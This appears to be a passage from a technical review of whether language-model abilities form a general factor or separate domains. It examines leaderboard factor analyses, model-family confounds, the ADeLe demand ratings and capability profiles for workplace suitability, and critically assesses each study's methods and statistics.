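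Shared training data can have the same effect. If only some developers train on a large collection of worked problems, their models may score higher in mathematics, science and programming alike. Outsiders can rarely check this directly. Hardy and colleagues used the contributor who submitted each model to the Open LLM Leaderboard as a rough stand-in for its training data and methods. The contributor explained about 9% of the variance in scores, more than the model's architecture (4%) and type of fine-tuning (2%) combined.

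Many entries on that leaderboard are also closely related. Making a new base model is expensive, so most contributors fine-tune an existing one (train it a little further) or merge several models into one. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) traces 3,360 of the 4,576 entries to a known base model, including 332 that derive from Qwen2.5-14B.

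An analysis that treats such relatives as independent has less evidence than it seems to. If $n$ models come in families of $m$, and a share $\rho$ of the variance in scores lies between families, the effective sample size for estimating an average is

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 4,000 models in families of 100 and $\rho = 0.5$, that is only 79.

Scores can also be correlated because some models are fine-tuned from the same base model. Suppose one base model is good at both mathematics and following instructions, and another is bad at both. Pooling their fine-tuned versions would produce a strong correlation between scores on the two skills, even if the skills were unrelated among the versions of either base model.

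The patterns differ between model families. Jin and colleagues ran a separate component analysis for each of the eight most common base models. Five gave nearly the same three leading components, while Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B differed clearly. The researchers also hid some scores of models based on Qwen2.5-14B and reconstructed them better with data from that family alone than with the whole leaderboard.

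### Adding size to the factor model

Kearns argues that existing methods wrongly treat scale as a capability. Ordinary factor analysis, for example, does not include model size as a variable. If size raises every score, the method will tend to produce a large factor that tracks size, because it can explain shared variance only through factors.

The other method is observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. These predict a model's performance on a new task from its scores on other benchmarks, rather than from its size or training compute as an ordinary scaling law does. Ruan and colleagues ran a component analysis on 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks, treated the first three components as capabilities, and fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts performance on the new task from those capabilities. Model families differ in the rate at which they turn compute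 into capabilities, but the capabilities mean the same thing for all families.

The first component in that study explained about 80% of the variance. Kearns objects to using components here because the analyst extracts them before accounting for model size, so the first component absorbs the effect of size. Kearns also objects that component analysis has no term for errors specific to one test, so quirks such as an awkward answer format get counted as part of the capabilities.

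Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, has five capabilities and gives size an explicit role:

$$F_k = w_k \log n + u_k, \qquad z_i = \lambda_{i1}F_1 + \dots + \lambda_{i5}F_5 + e_i.$$

Here $n$ is the number of parameters, $F_k$ is a capability, and $u_k$ is the part of that capability that size doesn't explain. The score on task $i$ is $z_i$, after a transformation that allows for guessing and for the S-shaped relation between capability and score, and $e_i$ is the part of the score specific to that task. Size can affect a score only through the capabilities.

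The data were results from 4,395 models on 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, the leaderboard's set of mixed reasoning puzzles. The tasks include counting objects, spotting sarcasm, and tracking items as people swap them.

#### How much size explains

Size alone explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in each task. After Kearns removed its effect, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A standard formula helps interpret this drop. If two tasks correlate at $r$ and size explains a share $v$ of the variance in each, their correlation with size held constant is

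$$\frac{r - v}{1 - v}.$$

When scores on two tasks correlate at $r = 0.64$ and model size explains 31% of the variance in each, controlling for size lowers the correlation to 0.48. If size were the only thing the tasks had in common, their scores would have correlated at just 0.31, so size accounts for roughly half of the original correlation and something else must account for the rest.

Kearns calls the general factor illusory. An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, but in the structured model the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%.

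However, the transformation of the scores, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformed scores but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation alone had almost the same effect as the full model. Size also still explains 55% of the variance in one of the full model's factors, compared with 47% for the original dominant factor. Because the full model lets its factors correlate, it doesn't rule out a general ability.

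The three factors may partly reflect how difficult the tasks are. The first covers simple tasks such as counting, where scores rise at small model sizes. The second covers sarcasm and judgements about causes, where scores rise at larger sizes. The third covers tasks with many steps, such as tracking swapped objects, and the models that can do them are mostly the largest. A single ability could produce all three factors, as in the earlier example of easy and hard tests.

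Correcting for model size can also remove too much. If larger models do better because they have more of a real general ability, the correction removes part of that ability too. A correlation with size can't show whether the general factor is a stand-in for size or an ability that size increases.

#### Predicting a task left out of the model

Kearns tested the model's predictions by leaving out one task at a time. Kearns determined each AI model's capabilities from the other 18 tasks, then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to learn how those scores depend on capabilities, and predicted the top 20%.

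| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 tasks. If each were equally likely to win any given task, the structured model would win at least 12 tasks 18% of the time. Kearns reports that the difference in average error is not statistically significant. About 70% of that difference comes from a single task about the order of events. Without that task, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99.

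Predictions from size alone have about three times the error of the structured model's. If size were the only factor affecting scores on all the tasks, scores on 18 of them could hardly have improved the prediction for the nineteenth so much.

### Six structures for the same answers

Hardy and colleagues used nearly 88 million answers to individual questions from 4,287 entries on the same leaderboard. The leaderboard's six benchmarks contain over 20,000 questions, too many for a factor model, so they drew 400 random sets with a few questions from each benchmark, fitted six possible structures to each set, and combined the results.

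The bifactor structure, which they prefer, explains each answer by a general factor $g$ and a factor $s_k$ specific to the benchmark the question comes from:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_g\, g\, +\, a_k s_k\, -\, b)}}.$$

The question's difficulty is $b$, and $a_g$ and $a_k$ set how strongly each factor affects the chance of success. The factors are uncorrelated, so $s_k$ is what the questions in a benchmark share beyond the general factor. Two models can get the same score with different combinations of factors. On a mathematics question with $a_g = 1$, $a_k = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, a model with $g = 1$ and a mathematics factor of −1 has a 62% chance of success, as does a model with $g = 0.5$ and a mathematics factor of 0.

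The table compares the six structures on how well they reproduce the correlations between questions (RMSEA, where lower is better) and how well they predict answers that weren't used to fit them (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a structure rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would get 0.5.

| Structure | Description | RMSEA | AUC |
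|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One factor per benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Single factor | One factor for all questions | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general factor acts through the benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One factor per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general factor plus uncorrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
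| Correlated bifactor | The same, with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The independent-factors structure predicts individual answers as well as the bifactor one, even though it assumes that a model's ability in mathematics is unrelated to its ability in science. Predicting one answer doesn't require knowing how benchmarks relate, just as a teacher can predict a pupil's next mathematics mark from the others without knowing the pupil's marks in science. But the structure reproduces the correlations between benchmarks poorly, because it predicts that they are all zero. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect, it scores 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the bifactor structure.

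The single factor, by contrast, allows benchmarks to correlate but leaves out what is specific to each one, so it predicts individual answers less well. The gap is not enormous, and it shrinks to 0.91 against 0.87 for the median results. Still, the two measures together are decent evidence for both a general factor and some benchmark-specific ones.

The correlated-factors structure's low AUC of 0.73 is harder to explain. Hardy and colleagues warn that flexible structures tend to overfit, but this one adds only 15 correlations to the independent structure, which shouldn't cause much overfitting with thousands of models. An estimation problem seems more likely, so the low AUC is weak evidence against correlated abilities.

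The bifactor structure doesn't describe the data accurately either. Its comparative fit index of 0.80 is well below the usual standard of 0.95, although Hardy and colleagues argue that researchers set such standards using much smaller data sets. They also point out that in human data, bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor. Nobody has studied whether the same happens with language models.

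#### What the factors leave unexplained

If the factors captured everything the questions have in common, answers to different questions would be unrelated among models with the same factor values. Psychologists call this local independence. Hardy and colleagues checked pairs of questions and found persistent leftover correlations under all six structures. All six also underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related.

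Scores on a chemistry question and a murder mystery question could correlate just because some models share a quirk, such as often putting their answers in the wrong format. They could also correlate because models with the same base probably make many of the same mistakes.

The researchers also shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark and refitted the structures. The more flexible structures could still fit well, so a good fit does not prove that the benchmark labels describe real groups of skills.

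These problems affect rankings most at the top. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by the general factor, after allowing for contributors and other sources of noise. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### Comparing models with the same base

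Jin and colleagues accounted for relatedness between models by comparing only models that share a base. This is stricter than correcting for size, because all versions of Qwen2.5-14B share their original training data and compute as well as their size. Any remaining differences come from what contributors did afterwards.

The aim was to find out whether some capabilities affect others. If instruction following affects mathematics, for example, then training that improves the first should also raise the second, but not the other way round. Finding such an order in leaderboard scores requires strong assumptions:

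- Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few capabilities, three in this case, and the weights are the same for every base model.
- Within each family, capabilities affect one another in a fixed order without loops. The order is the same in every family, but the strength of each effect can differ.
- Each capability also has its own source of variation, which is independent of the others and not normally distributed.
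- Fine-tuning changes benchmark scores by changing the capabilities. Training a model on a benchmark's answers would violate this.

The third assumption makes it possible to infer a direction. Suppose instruction following affects mathematics. If an analyst subtracts the part of the mathematics score that instruction following predicts, the remainder is independent of instruction following. If the analyst instead subtracts the part of the instruction-following score that mathematics predicts, the remainder is uncorrelated with the mathematics score but still depends on it, for example because the remainder's spread changes as the mathematics score rises. If the scores were normally distributed, the remainder would be independent in both cases, and both directions would fit equally well.

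Each benchmark may measure a mix of several capabilities, so the method also needs data from more than one model family. It assumes that each benchmark's mix is the same for every family, while the effects of capabilities on one another vary between families. Comparing families therefore helps to separate the mix from those effects.

Across more than 1,500 models, the capabilities formed a chain from general problem solving to instruction following to advanced mathematics. The first closely follows scores on BIG-Bench Hard, the second follows scores on the instruction-following test IFEval, and the third is almost identical to the score on the hardest problems in MATH. The sources of variation were nearly independent, and their violation of independence was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

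The chain fits this well partly because of which model families were chosen. Jin and colleagues started with eight base models and set aside the three with different component patterns. They then dropped a fourth, Qwen2-7B, because the chain fitted better without it. When they later added two smaller base models, the link from instruction following to mathematics remained. But the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, so the first link in the chain is less certain than the second.

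The names of the capabilities also depend partly on the researchers' choices. The method cannot distinguish a capability from a mixture of it and the ones before it, so the researchers picked the mixture that best matched a single benchmark.

#### An experiment on the second link

Jin and colleagues tested the link to mathematics by fine-tuning four base models on the roughly 500 examples in IFEval's instruction data. One of the four, Gemma-2-9B, was not in the group of models where they had found the chain.

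| Base model | Instruction following | Mathematics | Largest change on the other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% to 50% | 5% to 5% | 3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% to 50% | 23% to 28% | 1 point |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% to 55% | 29% to 32% | 4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% to 63% | 13% to 12% | 3 points |

Mathematics scores improved a little in the two Qwen models and not at all in the others, although the others had gained far more in instruction following. Jin and colleagues regard the results as support for the link and note that their analysis had also found a larger effect in Qwen models. The support looks thin, because Llama-3-8B was one of the models used to derive the chain and its mathematics score did not change. Perhaps its mathematical ability was too weak for better instruction following to help.

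Even the Qwen models may have improved at following instructions rather than at mathematics itself. A model that solves a problem but writes the answer in the wrong form gets no credit, so learning to follow instructions can raise its score without improving its reasoning. Jin and colleagues make this point themselves. If they are right, some of the correlation between the two benchmarks comes from a demand that both tests share, like the long written instructions in the earlier example of memory and reasoning.

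### What stays separate once size is controlled

Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably a few questions from each benchmark measure its factor, first with independent factors and then in the bifactor structure, after the general factor has accounted for its share of the variance. They also estimated how each factor in the bifactor structure changes when a model has ten times as many parameters, controlling for contributor and type of fine-tuning.

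| | Reliability, independent factors | Reliability, bifactor | Effect of ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 0.84 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| MATH, hardest level | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 0.62 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
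| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Model size raises benchmark scores mostly through the general factor. Knowledge is the exception, since larger models score higher on it than their general factor alone would predict. For the other benchmarks, there is little sign that size improves the skill specific to each one, so a rising score on BIG-Bench Hard mostly reflects whatever also raises the other scores.

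Instruction following and mathematics remain fairly distinct after the general factor is removed, and Jin and colleagues separated the same two capabilities from general problem solving. This agreement is encouraging, but the two findings are not independent because both studies used the same leaderboard.

The other four benchmarks may still each measure something specific, despite their low reliabilities. By the standard formula, a test with a reliability of 0.25 would reach 0.77 if it were ten times as long and the extra questions measured the same thing. BIG-Bench Hard has thousands of questions, so a longer test might clearly show a specific skill, though it would still be small compared with the general factor.

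The fine-tuning experiment gives the most direct evidence that any of these skills is separate. Training on only about 500 examples raised instruction-following scores by 17 to 47 points and changed no other score by more than 5. A single ability behind all six tests could not produce that pattern. But the training examples came from IFEval itself, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with that test.

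General problem solving seems to depend much more on the original training. Jin and colleagues found that training compute, together with whether a model had been fine-tuned, explained 57% of the variance in scores on BIG-Bench Hard, and that fine-tuning made almost no difference on average. Epoch's two worlds may therefore describe different stages of development. The original training raises many scores together, as in the deep world, and fine-tuning can then improve one skill without improving the rest.

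Reasoning and knowledge, which *A Definition of AGI* scores as separate domains, are the hardest to tell apart in these data. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro contribute to the same capability in the causal study, and neither has a reliable factor of its own in the bifactor structure. Scores on the two benchmarks respond differently to model size, which hints that reasoning and knowledge are not identical. Fine-tuning several base models only on new facts, then checking whether their reasoning scores change, would be a better test.

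## Rating what each test demands and predicting performance

Two questions on a benchmark labeled "reasoning" may need quite different abilities. Instead of relying on the label, an evaluator can rate how much of each ability each question demands. A system's level on an ability is the demand at which it starts to fail. If the resulting profile of levels is accurate, it should predict which new questions the system will get right.

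Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues applied this method on a large scale in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which Nature published in 2026. Their battery, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), has 16,108 questions covering 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. They tested 15 language models on it, from small early ones to OpenAI's o1.

### Eighteen scales

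Each question gets 18 ratings. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people think. Five are for knowledge, from natural science to everyday facts. The other two, atypicality and volume, can make a question harder without demanding more of any one ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before, and volume is how long a competent person would need to answer it. Ten easy sums in one question have a higher volume than a single sum, but they demand no more quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% with four options.

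The scales run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer a question at each higher level of any scale. About one person in 100 could answer a level 3 question, and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. The rule is meant to make a given level equally demanding on every scale.

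At least one of the paper's examples breaks the rule. In the Sally–Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds. Only one person in 1,000 should manage level 4, but most five-year-olds pass this task. Level 4 in social understanding may therefore be much easier than level 4 in physics.

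OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each question on each scale. For each rating, it received a description of every level with three example questions, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole number. A medical question about a 58-year-old man got these ratings.

| Level | Demands |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied science (which includes medicine) |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural science |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
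| 2 | Attention, finding relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal science, volume |
| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one doesn't know |
| 0 | Abstraction and learning, understanding other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social science |

A wrong answer to this question would most likely come from a lack of medical knowledge, but a model could also misread the text or reason incorrectly.

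To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions on each scale, with three people rating each question, and then settled their larger disagreements by discussion. The agreement index they used compares the variance of the ratings, $s^2$, with the variance of random ratings, which is 35/12 on a six-level scale:

$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{35/12}.$$

Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before their discussion, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. Researchers usually regard anything above 0.7 as good, but the index is lenient: two raters who always differed by exactly one level would also get 0.83. The ratings are probably accurate to within about one level, which is rather coarse for a scale with only six.

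### Benchmarks that demand more than their label

A good test of one ability should demand that ability at a wide range of levels and demand little else. Many of the 20 benchmarks failed to meet one of these two criteria. LogiQA, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning, also demanded a considerable amount of nearly every other ability. Three tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Most questions across the benchmarks demanded no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds.

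*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of research it took part in, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another. An evaluator who uses only one benchmark to measure reasoning could therefore make a model look excellent or very poor, depending on which one they choose.

These ratings describe what a person would need to answer. A model might reach the same answer another way, so the ratings alone can't show which abilities it used.

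### Disabling part of a model

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) looked inside the models to determine what each test demands. They defined ten abilities, drawing on CHC theory, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten experts reviewed a sample and identified the ability a question was meant to test 92% of the time.

The next step was to find the parameters that mattered most for each ability. If $L$ is the model's error on the questions for one ability, the importance of parameter $\theta_j$ is

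$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right|,$$

which estimates how much the error would change if the parameter were zero. Kim and colleagues set the top 1% or so to zero, leaving alone the attention layers that connect words to their context, and retested the model on ten benchmarks. The impact of an ability on a benchmark is the share of the model's score above chance that disappears:

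$$\text{impact} = \frac{\text{original score} - \text{score after disabling}}{\text{original score} - \text{chance}}.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, LogiQA depended most on reasoning about time and everyday causes, and only moderately on deduction. This fits the ADeLe ratings, which also suggest that "logical reasoning" is too narrow a label for LogiQA. Disabling the model's factual knowledge raised its LogiQA score by a point or two. Kim and colleagues think outside knowledge may lead the model to plausible wrong answers, although a change that small could also be chance. MBPP, a programming test, depended on nearly all ten abilities.

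Other results suggest that the method damages more than the ability it targets. Disabling quantitative reasoning lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, from 77.3% to 74.2% (an impact of 0.04), and on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, from 17.9% to 13.6% (an impact of 0.24). Factual questions are unlikely to depend more on arithmetic than arithmetic problems do. Setting the same number of randomly chosen parameters to zero would show how much of each loss is general damage.

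Kim and colleagues also compared benchmark profiles across three small models from different companies and found an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. They take this as a sign of broad consistency, but it is poor evidence that the models share a structure, because two lists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1 would typically have a similarity of 0.85 or more by the same formula.

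This method also starts from human categories, which is a deeper problem. Researchers can find the parameters that matter most for any set of questions, even one that mixes several abilities, so finding them doesn't show that the model's abilities divide into those categories.

### Reading an ability off a curve

To estimate a model's level on one ability, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand is higher. The medical question above counts only towards knowledge of applied science. They then plot the share of correct answers at each demand level $d$ and fit a falling curve:

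$$P(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d - a)}}.$$

The ability $a$ is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time, and $k$ is how steeply its success rate falls as demand rises. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Zhou and colleagues report the area under the curve, $\frac{1}{k}\ln(1 + e^{ka})$, which is almost equal to $a$ for capable models and never negative for weak ones.

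An ability measured this way doesn't depend on how many hard questions a benchmark contains. Llama got 62% of the 3,785 natural science questions right. If an evaluator repeated the 699 hardest ones 500 times, Llama's accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The estimate also uses only one model's results, so it stays the same when other models come out, unlike estimates from factor analysis or the Epoch Capabilities Index.

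The method does not measure strong models well. No question is rated above 5, so an ability of 6 or 7 is an extrapolation. That extrapolation depends partly on Zhou and colleagues' assumption that every model would fail at level 20, which they give half of the total weight in the fit. o1 already got 84% of the battery right, and the best models of 2026 would probably be near or beyond the top of most scales. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

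The estimates for the 18 abilities are not independent either. A question rated 4 for both logic and abstraction counts towards both estimates, so a failure caused by weak logic also lowers the estimate for abstraction. Such overlaps are common because hard questions tend to be hard in several ways. The ratings for abstraction correlate above 0.8 with those on two other scales. These correlations are between the demands of questions, so they don't show whether models that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others, as a general factor would imply.

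A sample of 6,179 questions gave nearly the same profiles as the full battery. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small subsets of other benchmarks, so testing takes less compute.

### Predicting which questions a model gets right

Kearns's model predicted scores on whole tasks, but the demand ratings can also predict success on a single question. For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on the 19 ratings and that model's past results. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text: a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B and one that averaged numerical codes for the words.

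The table shows how well each predictor separates successes from failures, measured by AUC. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The averages give more weight to the more accurate language models.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word codes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
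| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Predictions from the ratings are clearly better than predictions from the text on benchmarks the predictor has never seen. Their probabilities are also more accurate on these benchmarks, where predicted and actual success rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Once the ratings exist, training takes about four seconds on a laptop chip, while fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

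Microsoft describes the result as about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That number appears to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUC is different from accuracy. For example, always predicting that o1 will succeed would be 84% accurate but have an AUC of only 0.5.

#### A profile against a single number

The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether ability needs dividing into domains. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 and predicted success from that one number. Predictions from the 19 ratings were better by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks. On the new benchmarks, the gain was larger for GPT-4o (0.83 against 0.73) than for o1 (0.71 against 0.67).

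The comparison puts the single difficulty rating at a slight disadvantage, since a scale from 1 to 5 can sort questions into only five groups. A finer scale might narrow the gap. Part of the advantage also comes from the three ratings that aren't about abilities or knowledge, although the other 16 alone still reach 0.73 on new benchmarks.

The random forest never uses a model's ability profile. It learns directly from past results which combinations of demands lead to failure. To test the profile itself, Zhou and colleagues compared each ability $a_i$ with the question's demand $d_i$, turned the difference into a chance of success,

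$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_i - d_i)}},$$

and combined the 18 chances, along with the chance of a lucky guess, in a power mean. The best of the three exponents they tried, 0.25, gave an AUC of 0.76 on the full battery. That is only slightly better than the 0.73 from one difficulty rating, and much worse than the 0.84 from the random forest.

The medical question shows a likely reason. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 on every scale. It has a 27% chance of meeting the demand for applied science and a 50% chance for natural science. Most of the other 16 demands are low, with chances of 73 to 98%. Leaving out lucky guesses, the power mean is 81%, because high chances on abilities the question hardly needs offset the low chance on the one it needs most. The profile may contain better information than this formula extracts, and a rule that gave more weight to the largest shortfalls might work better,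 though the geometric mean, which does this to some extent, had a slightly lower AUC of 0.74.

These results are decent evidence that rating several demands helps predict performance. They are weaker evidence that there are 18 separate abilities, since six ratings predict performance on new benchmarks almost as well as 19 do.

### Matching systems to jobs

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, from August 2026, applies the method to choosing AI systems for work. It uses its own list of 18 capabilities, such as planning, language and several kinds of memory. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated how much of each capability was needed to answer each of 19,535 benchmark questions.

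The two raters hardly agreed on attention control or on remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped both scales. On the other 16, the rank correlations between the raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. The researchers then merged the 16 scales into eight because many demands occurred together so often that the data could not separate the capabilities behind them. Existing benchmarks may therefore be unable to distinguish all the abilities on a long list, even if every one is real.

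The researchers profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. The profiles had similar shapes, with high values for factual memory, language and social understanding, and low values for planning, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out most in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37.

Comparisons between capabilities are uncertain because the researchers don't assume that level 4 on one scale is as demanding as level 4 on another. The average of 5.6 for factual memory is also higher than the level of any question in the battery.

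To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed employees in six broad fields, from warehouse work to programming, and kept 410 responses. Each employee chose the five most important of 18 work activities, then divided 100 points among the five capabilities that mattered most for each activity. Planning, language and memory were important for nearly every activity.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable system for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash was consistently second. A single overall score would have led an employer to the same choice. The profile made more difference among the other four systems. GPT-4o mini, for example, did relatively well at building rapport.

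The survey was more useful for choosing tasks than for choosing systems. Research, administration and data analysis became the top candidates for AI when the researchers combined suitability with each activity's importance to employees. At one company, which supplied 35 of the responses, the clearest opportunities were communication and research.

The suitability scores can rank systems but can't give the chance that a system would do the work well, because employees rated how important each capability was rather than how much of it a task demands. The employees also described what people need, but a programmer may rely on planning where a language model relies on patterns from its training data.

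The researchers acknowledge that their tests, which are mostly text, under-represent perception, long-range planning and interactive tool use. Current systems seem weakest and differ most in these areas, so the real differences in suitability may be larger than the measured ones. The researchers also tested the models on their own, while companies usually deploy them with extra memory and tools. For example, a program that records where things are could make up for a model's poor tracking of objects. The researchers say the way to find out where human accounts of a job don't apply to AI is to check the profiles against the results of real deployments.
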